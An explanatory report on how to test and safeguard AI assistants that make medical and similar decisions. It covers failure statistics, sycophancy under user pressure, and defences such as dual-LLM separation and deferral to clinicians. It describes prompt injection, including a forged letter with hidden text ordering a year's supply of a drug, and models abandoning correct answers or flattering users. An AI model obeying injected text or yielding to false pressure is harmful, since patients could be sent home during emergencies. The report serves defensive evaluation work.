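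A system that has run for a given number of hours without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. The same formula works for cases. After 3,000 clean cases, a service that receives 10,000 questions a day has a 3,000 in 13,000 chance, or 23%, of completing its first day without a failure.

### Why related cases count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but researchers often run many versions of the same case. The 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health study, for example, came from 16 variants of each of 60 vignettes. A model that misjudges one variant will probably misjudge others, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma attack.

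The within-case correlation, $\rho$, measures how closely the results for one vignette go together. At 0, one response gives no information about the next. At 1, all the responses to a vignette succeed or fail together. With $m$ responses per vignette, the number of independent responses that would provide the same information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, which is not a figure from the study, the 960 responses provide as much information as $960/8.5$, or about 113, independent responses. If all 960 had been correct, a tester who treated them as independent would have put the failure rate below 0.31%. Accounting for the correlation gives a more realistic bound of 2.7%.

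Running the same vignettes more times would barely help. With 160 responses to each vignette instead of 16, the total would be 9,600, but the effective sample size would rise only from 113 to 119. Even 119 is an overestimate, because the vignettes came in pairs that shared a scenario.

Joy and Farhan measured the effect of this kind of repetition in their data. Each model had 2,400 conversations, but they covered only 60 topics. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of whole topics, and of cases within them, and measured how much the results varied. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-Mini's conversation rate ran from 43.9% to 57.2%, which is the width that roughly 220 independent conversations would give. With 2,400 independent conversations, it would have run from about 48% to 52%.

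Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a model fails on a case occasionally or every time. When Joy and Farhan reran four models with different random seeds, the average number of messages before the first unsafe answer hardly changed, but the verdicts on individual answers often did. A single run can therefore be adequate for comparing models on average but unreliable for identifying which patients are at risk.

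### When the grader makes mistakes

In large tests, the grader that decides whether each answer was a failure is usually another language model. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 0.1% of its answers, and the grader catches every one but also flags 1% of good answers by mistake. In 10,000 answers there would be 10 real failures and about 100 false alarms. The measured failure rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. If the developer then cut the model's dangerous errors by 90%, the measured rate would fall only to about 1.0%.

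With such a grader, even a perfect model would have practically no chance of getting through 3,000 answers without a false alarm. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem, because the false-alarm rate is uncertain too. People would have to check about 150,000 good answers to estimate that rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

It takes much less work for people to read only the 110 flagged answers and dismiss the false alarms. They won't see the failures that the grader missed, but testers can estimate how many there are by planting known failures among the answers. If the grader catches all 300 planted failures, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1%, provided that they are as subtle as the real ones.

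Current graders are much less accurate than the one in this example. When Joy and Farhan had a second model regrade the answers of five Qwen models, the two graders disagreed about whether an answer was unsafe in 8.6% to 17.9% of cases. Such graders are accurate enough to distinguish GPT-5.4-Mini's 21.9% from the worst model's 67.9%, but far too inaccurate to check a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The answer key can be wrong too. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test in which a model plays a customer service agent. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, the models' accuracy rose significantly. If the key is unreliable, developers may end up training a good model to give worse answers.

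### Very rare failures

Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would have to run for more than 1.1 million years to produce one failure. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would still need 114 years.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than in real use. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. A medical assistant is closer to this exception than to flight software, because a patient may ask about chest pain once in a lifetime and a tester can simulate thousands of patients at once. Most of Joy and Farhan's 240,000 answers came from models they ran themselves, and those experiments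 took only about 250 to 300 hours of processor time.

Butler and Finelli added that testers must work out whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depended more on whether people could trust the test equipment and the method of judging results. They also said that, contrary to a common misreading of their work, they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

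Testing a medical assistant is limited by the supply of distinct cases with an agreed answer. If a physician needed five minutes to write or check each one, 300,000 cases would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Testing against a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about seven weeks, which a health service could afford.

Testing the parts of a system separately can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that, in separate tests, a model fails in 1 case in 1,000 and a checker misses 1 failure in 100. If the checker is just as good on the cases that the model gets wrong, the system's failure rate is the product of the two, 1 in 100,000, and showing this takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independent failures are unlikely because an input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one,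 so another program is more likely to fail on it too. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

To justify the multiplication, the testers would need to show that the checker catches 99% of the model's real failures. By the rule of three, the checker would have to catch all of 300 real failures. If the model fails once in 1,000 cases, finding that many takes about 300,000 cases, so the shortcut doesn't reduce testing unless testers can find failures faster than by chance.

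Newer methods find failures faster. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sample answers from that version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If a harmful answer has a 2% chance in the unsafe version and a 0.002% chance in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and also worked for sycophancy.

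Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause its answers partway through and devote more of the remaining budget to those that seem, from the model's internal representations, to be heading towards a failure. A hospital that rents a closed model usually can't see or alter those representations, so in practice only the developer or an auditor with special access could use either method.

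Both methods estimate how often a model fails on a given message, but not how much that rate depends on the wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one version of a question is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail when another patient words it differently.

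### What a determined user can find

The rule of three applies only when users' inputs resemble the test cases. A random test of 3,000 job applications has a 3% chance of including the phrase from the previous section's example, which appeared in one application in 100,000. The test could find no failures, and its estimate of the failure rate would be correct until applicants started sharing the phrase.

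Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, offer a partial answer in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test message produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger collection of messages. To do this, they convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of messages grows, so they extend that line to get the forecast.

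As an invented example, suppose the worst message in 10 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a failure and the worst in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of messages. The worst message in 1,000 would then cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, the worst in 10,000 about once in 60, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 15. Testers could see signs of this risk after 100 messages, even if none had caused a failure.

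The researchers tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using messages that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a coming problem but not to prove that a model meets a limit, since the true rate could be 1 in 1,000 when the forecast is 1 in 10,000. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low about a third of the time.

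More importantly, the forecast assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages. The researchers simulated people who send many messages but don't learn from the replies, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Tang and colleagues found that an adaptive user made models give way much more often than a prepared script did, so this assumption matters a great deal for systems that judge claims.

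Deliberately searching for failures also has drawbacks. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to happen in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Testers can therefore report how hard they searched and what they found, but not a failure rate. For example, they might report that five skilled people spent 40 hours each and found no message that caused a failure. This is weaker than a statistical bound, but it addresses the threat that random testing leaves out.

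### New versions

A test result applies only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues ask developers to retest whatever a change affects, but it's hard to know what a change to a language model will affect. For example, retraining a model to resist appeals to authority may also change how it responds to a patient's new symptoms.

Littlewood and Strigini considered the same problem in ordinary software. Most mathematical models of debugging assumed that each repair works, but a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount. They thought developers could gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Developers can't simply add test results from before a repair to those from after it. If a developer released an update every month and each version passed 3,000 trials, the year's 36,000 trials would not show that the latest version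 fails less than once in 12,000 cases.

A good record helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a developer's last $n$ products all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the next one has a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ chance of meeting it. After ten successful updates, that chance is 11 in 12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh falls short. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody can be sure that the earlier ten met the limit.

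Buyers might hope that new versions at least become steadily more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete 165 research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times, gave the models five rewordings of each instruction, made some of the tools fail on purpose and changed the format of the data. They measured four dimensions of reliability:

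| Dimension | What it covers | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, steps and cost on repeated runs | Still low; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording, tool failures or format changes | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better matched on average, but no clear progress on GAIA in telling successes from failures |
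| Safety | How often a model breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall score combines the first three dimensions. The researchers kept safety separate because an average could hide catastrophic harm in 1% of cases if the model behaves well in the other 99%.

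The study is small. Five runs of a task can reveal wild inconsistency, but five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The study covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and used a language model to judge rule violations. It also leaves out adversarial attacks. One of the airline rules was to resist customers who try to get around company policy, but nobody searched for wording that would succeed. A model could score well on all four dimensions and still give in to a determined user. Harmless rewording still disrupts many models, which suggests they would also struggle with rewording intended to get around the rules.

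### A minimal test

A test of the chest pain assistant could start with 300 distinct emergencies for which several physicians agree on the answer. Under a limit of 2.5%, 120 cases with no failures would technically be enough, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 55% of the time. The same model would pass a test of 300 cases that allows two failures 81% of the time. The larger test is also slightly less likely to pass a model whose true failure rate is at the limit.

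The testers would run every emergency five times, once with each of the four kinds of influence (framing, pressure, false facts and prompt injection) and once as a control. Each conversation would last five messages and count as a failure if any answer told the patient to wait. In the control, the patient would send the same number of neutral follow-up messages. The order of the arguments should vary between conversations, because it can affect the failure rate. Each kind of influence would have its own 300 cases, so good results on framing couldn't obscure a weakness to false facts.

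Borderline cases need different scoring because more than one answer is acceptable. Testers would count every change of answer, in either direction, and run the control twice to see how often the answer changes by chance. Suppose the answer differs between the two controls in 10 of 200 borderline cases, and between a control and the influenced version in 30. The influence would then account for roughly 20 changes, or 10% of cases. Testers would also need a set of clearly minor complaints to check whether the assistant does well on emergencies only because it sends everyone to hospital.

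Another 100 or so conversations would contain valid corrections. In some, the patient would report new symptoms that turn a mild ache into an emergency. In others, a test result that the system can confirm would make a less urgent answer correct. The testers would mix these with the pressure conversations and write them in the same style, so that a model couldn't pass by always keeping its first answer or always changing it.

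The 1,500 conversations about emergencies would produce 7,500 answers. A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 75 of them, few enough for two clinicians to read. After an update, the testers would repeat the test with some of the cases replaced, because the developer might have tuned the new version to the old cases.

Finally, skilled testers would try to break the assistant within a fixed limit on time and messages. They would adapt to each reply, as a persistent user would. Whenever they found a message that worked, they would try it on 50 new emergencies, because a single success may be luck. If the message works in 30 of the 50, the assistant isn't ready, even if it passed every other part of the test.

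## Which safeguards lower the failure rate, and by how much?

If an assistant fails this kind of test, its developer can rewrite the model's instructions, retrain the model, or limit what it reads and does. The service that uses it can also pass uncertain cases to a person, or have someone review every decision. Rewriting the instructions takes the least work and usually helps least. Keeping the user's argument out of the decision protects much better against pressure and prompt injection, but no software can protect against a false statement that nobody can check.

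### Better instructions

Warnings in the prompt reduced failures in the hospital obedience study and in Joy and Farhan's five-message test, but many failures remained. The warning in the five-message test told models to ignore the user's later comments and corrections, which could make them overcorrect. If a man with a mild ache later wrote that the pain had spread to his jaw, a model that followed the warning exactly would ignore the new symptom.

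Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tried a more balanced instruction, which told the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B to accept correct information and resist incorrect information. On knowledge questions, the model still abandoned 94.8% of its correct answers after three misleading messages, down from 96.7% without the instruction. On safety questions, the instruction lowered the rate from 94.2% to 81.1%, and the model also accepted more valid corrections.

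*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that turning a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than an explicit instruction to avoid it. Models deferred more to statements than to questions, and more still when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. Software could therefore change "my friend says it's nothing" to "could these symptoms be nothing?" before the model answers. This requires one extra model call per message, and the rewrite might drop a symptom.

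### Training on good and bad persuasion

Tan and colleagues also retrained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more likely. They used 2,246 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge or safety, half for training and half for testing. After the model answered a question, three messages argued for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. One version of the training rewarded only resistance to misleading messages. The other, which they call Holistic DPO, also rewarded accepting corrections.

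| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Trained only to resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

A buyer who measured only resistance would choose the second version, which almost never accepts a correction on safety questions. In A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), Nancy Chen, one of the researchers, warns that this kind of stubbornness could lead to disastrous decisions in medical triage. Some models often reject valid corrections even without special training. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted only 26.3% of them on safety questions.

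Holistic DPO did well on safety questions but left the model easy to mislead on knowledge questions. Its best-known result, a rise in accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5%, covers only safety questions, which A*STAR doesn't mention when it repeats the result. Part of that rise came from better accuracy before any persuasion, which training raised from 72.0% to 89.0%. If that starting accuracy had stayed at 72.0%, the same resistance would have given about 62%. The 70.3% acceptance rate is based on only about 50 questions, the ones the trained model first got wrong.

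A deeper limitation is that the corrective and misleading messages use the same techniques, one of which just repeats the claimed answer. A model can tell a valid correction from a false one only if it already has some idea which answer is right. This could explain why Holistic DPO worked better on safety questions, where the original model initially got 72.0% right, than on knowledge questions, where it got 37.4% right. A patient's claim about this morning's heart tracing is even harder to judge, because the model can't determine from its training whether the claim is true.

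Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tied the reward to evidence in the prompt instead. They paired each question with two passages that supported opposite answers, while a supposed authority always argued for the same answer. A model loses reward if it agrees with the authority when the passage contradicts it, or if it ignores the evidence. On a separate test in which the user hinted at a wrong answer, the training reduced sycophantic answers by 15 to 17 percentage points in five small models, but 53% to 64% of answers were still sycophantic. The models also didn't get better at challenging a question's premises, which they would need to do when a patient's question rests on a mistaken assumption.

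It isn't clear that a model can always learn both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained four small models to do both at once, both abilities improved in nine of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B rarely gave way to pressure before training, but it gave way more often on all four datasets after training meant to make it resist. A developer can therefore make a steady model worse with training that helped a less steady one.

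The researchers traced both yielding to pressure and accepting evidence to overlapping parts of the models, which may explain why changing one so often changes the other. They found the same conflict with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that steering brought models with 4 and 12 billion parameters roughly level with models of 120 billion or more, but the comparison used only ten patient records.

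Training to reduce sycophancy also has to target the right stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* examined every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and found that sycophancy arises mainly while models learn from general text and then from example answers. Correcting only the later stage, in which models learn from human preferences, could leave much of the problem in place. A hospital that rents a closed model usually can't redo any of these stages.

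### Separating facts, arguments and actions

A developer can also keep the user's argument away from the part of the system that decides. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives one reason to expect this to help, as it links yielding to how hard a user's claim is to check. All eight models in the study almost always kept to well-established facts, but on puzzles they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. A claim is much easier to refute when it can be looked up in a record.

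A man who takes 10 mg of a blood pressure drug and is dizzy every morning writes to a hypothetical prescription renewal service: "Sorry to be a pain. I'm a nurse and I've taken these for six years, so please don't make me wait. My doctor doubled the dose to 20 mg last month. No side effects." He attaches a letter that he adapted from an online template. The letter includes an instruction in tiny print for the system to approve a year's supply.

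First, a model reads the message and the letter and fills in a form with the drug, dose, side effects and other medicines. It can't contact the pharmacy or take any other action. The form has no field for an apology, a job or a wish to avoid waiting, so the model leaves these out.

Next, ordinary software compares the form with the pharmacy record. The record shows 10 mg and no later prescription, so the software marks the 20 mg as disputed. It finds nothing about dizziness, so it marks "no side effects" as reported only by the patient.

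The decision then comes from applying fixed rules to the marked form alone, without the message or the letter. Because the dose is disputed, the case goes to a clinician. If the man had given the correct dose, the renewal would have been approved under the rules.

Finally, the software that sends orders can only renew the recorded drug at the recorded dose for up to 90 days or pass the case to a clinician, so the order for a year's supply can't succeed.

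| Step | Framing | Pressure | False facts | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | Removes most of it | Removes most of it | Lets them through | Removes the order, though the text could still corrupt an entry |
| Check the records | No further effect | No further effect | Catches the dose but not the missing dizziness | Catches a corrupted dose |
| Decide from the form | Blocks the tone of the message | Blocks the argument | Escalates disputed entries | Blocks the hidden text |
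| Restrict the actions | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Prevents a new drug, a higher dose or a year's supply |

The weakest point is the form that the first model fills in. If the man writes that he is "a bit woozy in the mornings, but honestly it's nothing", the model has to decide whether that counts as a side effect, and his reassurance could affect its choice. Testers can measure this effect by giving the model the same facts with and without the reassurance and comparing the two forms. If the forms match, the fixed rules will produce the same decision from both.

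This design can also reject true claims. If the doctor doubled the dose but the record is out of date, the software will follow the record whatever the patient writes. A disputed entry should therefore go to someone who can phone the doctor, and shouldn't count as evidence that the patient is lying.

Concealment by patients remains the main gap. Suppose 100 renewal requests a year should be stopped, and an ordinary assistant would approve them all. In 40, the patient mentions a warning sign but argues that it doesn't matter. In 10, a document contains an injected order, and in 50, the patient hides a side effect. If this design stops 95% of the first two groups and none of the third, about 52 wrong renewals still go through. Only outside evidence, such as a recent blood pressure reading or a conversation with the patient, could reduce that number much further.

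### What published designs achieve and cost

Researchers have built similar separations to protect AI agents that read emails and web pages. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the "dual-LLM pattern", in which one model plans and takes actions without reading untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but can only return values. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a plan written as code and tracks where each piece of data came from. FIDES, also from 2025, gives every item a label. Anything derived from untrusted data is also treated as untrusted, and the software blocks important actions that depend on it unless a person approves them.

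These designs don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. By contrast, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences, including one that marks untrusted text for the model. Detectors add some protection, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that they only force attackers to deceive two systems instead of one.

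Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs with strict separation lowered task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a test with banking, travel and office tasks. They argue that this comparison with undefended agents is unfair, because it gives the secure agents no human help but assumes that someone approves every important action the undefended agents take.

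When nobody was available to approve actions, the secure agents completed more tasks than an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, the researchers' design, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the security rules in advance, so it can look for a permitted way to complete the task. In a second test, on simulated websites, injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

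CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA assume that the user is trustworthy and only outside documents might be hostile, and they let the user's request set the plan. In a prescription service, the patient has an interest in the outcome, so the service must write the plan and treat everything from the patient as untrusted. PRUDENTIA also lets the user vouch for a document so that the agent can act on it. That makes sense for someone's own to-do list, but a patient could vouch for a forged letter.

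A renewal follows the same steps every time, so the protection may cause fewer tasks to fail than in an open-ended office job, though Kolluri and colleagues didn't test a renewal service. Even against injection, the protection has limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that a guarantee of this kind holds only where the software tracks the data, which it rarely does everywhere.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

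A service can let a model decide only the cases in which its confidence exceeds a threshold and send the rest to staff. The share of cases the model decides is its coverage. Raising the threshold normally reduces both coverage and the error rate among the cases it decides. In an invented example, a model that decides all 1,000 cases makes 50 errors (5%). If it decides only the 800 in which it is most confident, it makes 16 (2%). If it decides only the top 300, it makes three (1%), and staff must decide the other 700.

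*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports 97% to 99% precision for a system that made recommendations in only 14% to 18% of cases. Specialists would still have to decide for more than four in five patients, a serious drawback where specialists are scarce. A single confidence threshold can also treat patients unequally. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstaining can harm people with conditions that are rare in the data, even when a model's confidence looks accurate on average.

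Models often fail to abstain when they should. In one check reported in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), human annotators thought that a clinician would defer or seek more information in 38 cases, but the model abstained in only five of them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking the patient for more information from referring the case to a clinician. Asking helps when the patient has left out a symptom, but not when the patient is hiding it.

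A confidence threshold also depends on the user being unable to change the model's confidence. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B general knowledge and science questions, then tried to persuade it to change its answers. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own wording. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 10 to 20 percentage points because the model became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. When they asked the model to state its confidence in words, the gap on one set of questions grew from 22.0 to 41.7 points.

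Suppose the chest pain assistant escalates any case to a nurse when its confidence is below 90%. Without the friend's opinion, it recommends an ambulance with 85% confidence, so a nurse checks the case. With the friend's opinion, it recommends that the man stay at home with 93% confidence, so nobody checks the changed answer.

In the dental imaging study, citing a specialist lowered the models' average stated confidence, but their accuracy fell further. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by training a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state. On one set of questions, the gap after persuasion fell from 26.4 to 2.3 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it was tested on small 2024 models with kinds of persuasion the researchers chose.

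A simpler safeguard is to escalate the case whenever the answer changes but the facts on the form don't. The service can also run the case without the user's arguments and compare the two decisions, which takes roughly twice the computation. Either check would flag the man's case in the example, regardless of the model's reported confidence.

Escalation also affects the person who receives the case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure. On the decisions where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the AI was deferring to the clinician recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then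 left more patients untreated than they did without AI.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to make the system withhold every wrong prediction, so a real system would probably do worse. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the experiment doesn't establish that. A service should therefore tell clinicians why it is sending them a case, for example because the dose doesn't match the pharmacy record.

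### When human review helps

Doctors often answer more accurately with a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

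Those averages don't show how well physicians catch the model's mistakes. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the model's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The groups are small, and the cases with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, these physicians had already written down their own answers, which should have made it easier to disagree with the model.

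Suppose a doctor working alone would stop 70 of 100 wrong recommendations. If she then read the model's view and kept her own as often as these physicians did, she would stop about 45. If every recommendation came with a source that seemed to support it, she would stop about 24. These estimates rely on data from a dermatology quiz, so they only illustrate how much protection a service could lose.

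Overreliance is sometimes less common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent.

Randomised trials also give little reason to assume that a doctor working with a model will outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis whether doctors received it as a first or a second opinion, but the combination didn't reliably outperform the AI alone. In an earlier study by Jabbour, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when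 visual explanations accompanied them.

The user is an even less reliable reviewer. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

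These replies concerned quarrels between people rather than medical decisions, and they differed in whether they approved of the user's conduct. But a patient who wants to hear that he can stay at home has a similar reason to welcome agreement. A service that judges its assistant by patients' ratings could therefore reward it for wrongly telling patients they can stay at home, which is the error the service most needs to prevent.

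A reviewer is an independent check only if they don't rely on the same account that misled the model. The table gives reasoned expectations, not measured rates.

| What the reviewer works from | Can the reviewer tell that the model gave way? | Can the reviewer catch a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's summary and recommendation | Rarely, because the summary may leave out the warning sign | Almost never |
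| The full conversation and the recommendation | Often, but the reviewer reads the same argument and the model's conclusion | Only if the patient contradicts himself |
| The conversation and records, with a decision before seeing the recommendation | Usually | If it conflicts with a record |
| The same, plus a call to the patient or the doctor | Usually | Sometimes, even if no record exists |

Doctronic's reviewers saw only what the AI had gathered, so they couldn't independently check for concealed side effects. Home Office caseworkers provide an independent check on an asylum summary only if they read the evidence before relying on the summary.

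More independent review costs more. If a service has 10,000 cases a day and a doctor spends five minutes on each, it needs about 100 doctors working eight-hour days. People who approve too many requests also stop reading them carefully, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Reviewing fewer cases thoroughly may therefore protect patients better than glancing at all of them, if the service selects them by something the patient can't easily influence, such as a disputed record or a random draw.

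A service can test its reviewers the way it tests an automated grader, by planting known errors in their queue. Some should be cases where the model gave in to a persuasive patient, and others should contain a false statement that only a phone call would expose. The service should measure the catch rate for each type separately.

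## What do laws and technical standards require today?

Few of the safeguards described so far are legally required. A rule would protect the man with chest pain only if it applied to his assistant, covered the influence of users, limited failures, required suitable evidence and made someone responsible for checking that evidence. Most current rules meet one or two of these conditions. Some pilot programs in Utah set numerical targets, but these measure agreement with doctors, not failures that users cause.

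### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, examining asylum claims and triaging emergency patients. AI in medical devices that need outside certification is also high-risk. A system on the list may not count as high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, an exception that could apply to tools that summarise files.

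A general chatbot is harder to classify, because its category depends on what the provider intends it for. Millions of people can ask a chatbot about their symptoms even if its provider never offered it as a triage system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. It sets no numerical minimum. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they choose how to measure it.

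Two paragraphs of the article are relevant to users. One requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. That could cover pressure and framing, although it mentions neither. The other requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it lists inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction in a CV fits this description fairly well, but a patient who insists on an answer is an authorised user and exploits no technical flaw in the usual sense. Neither paragraph easily covers false facts supplied by a user, because a model that reasons correctly from them has not malfunctioned.

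For nearly all the listed uses, providers assess their own systems and keep technical documentation, which national authorities can demand. An outside body must check the AI in certified medical devices.

According to Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review of 2025, the high-risk requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, with some deadlines in August 2027. Later amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so Article 15 doesn't yet bind the providers of these systems.

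Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing "harmonised standards", and a provider that follows one can presume that its system meets the matching part of the law. The bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025. The first draft released for public comment came out that October and covered quality management. Until a harmonised standard for accuracy and robustness takes effect, each provider must work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

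### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to interpret this exemption more broadly.

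That condition helps a doctor catch bad reasoning, but it doesn't help when the reasoning is sound and the patient's account is false. The exemption also sets no failure rate, because it takes software out of FDA review.

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a program sold to tell people whether they need emergency care could be a medical device. But a company can present a chatbot as a source of information. OpenAI, for example, introduced ChatGPT Health as a support for medical care, not a tool for diagnosis or treatment. The man with chest pain may treat the answer as a diagnosis, but as with the EU's list, the company's stated purpose matters more than how people use the product.

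From 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Hospitals will then get less information about some of the tools they buy.

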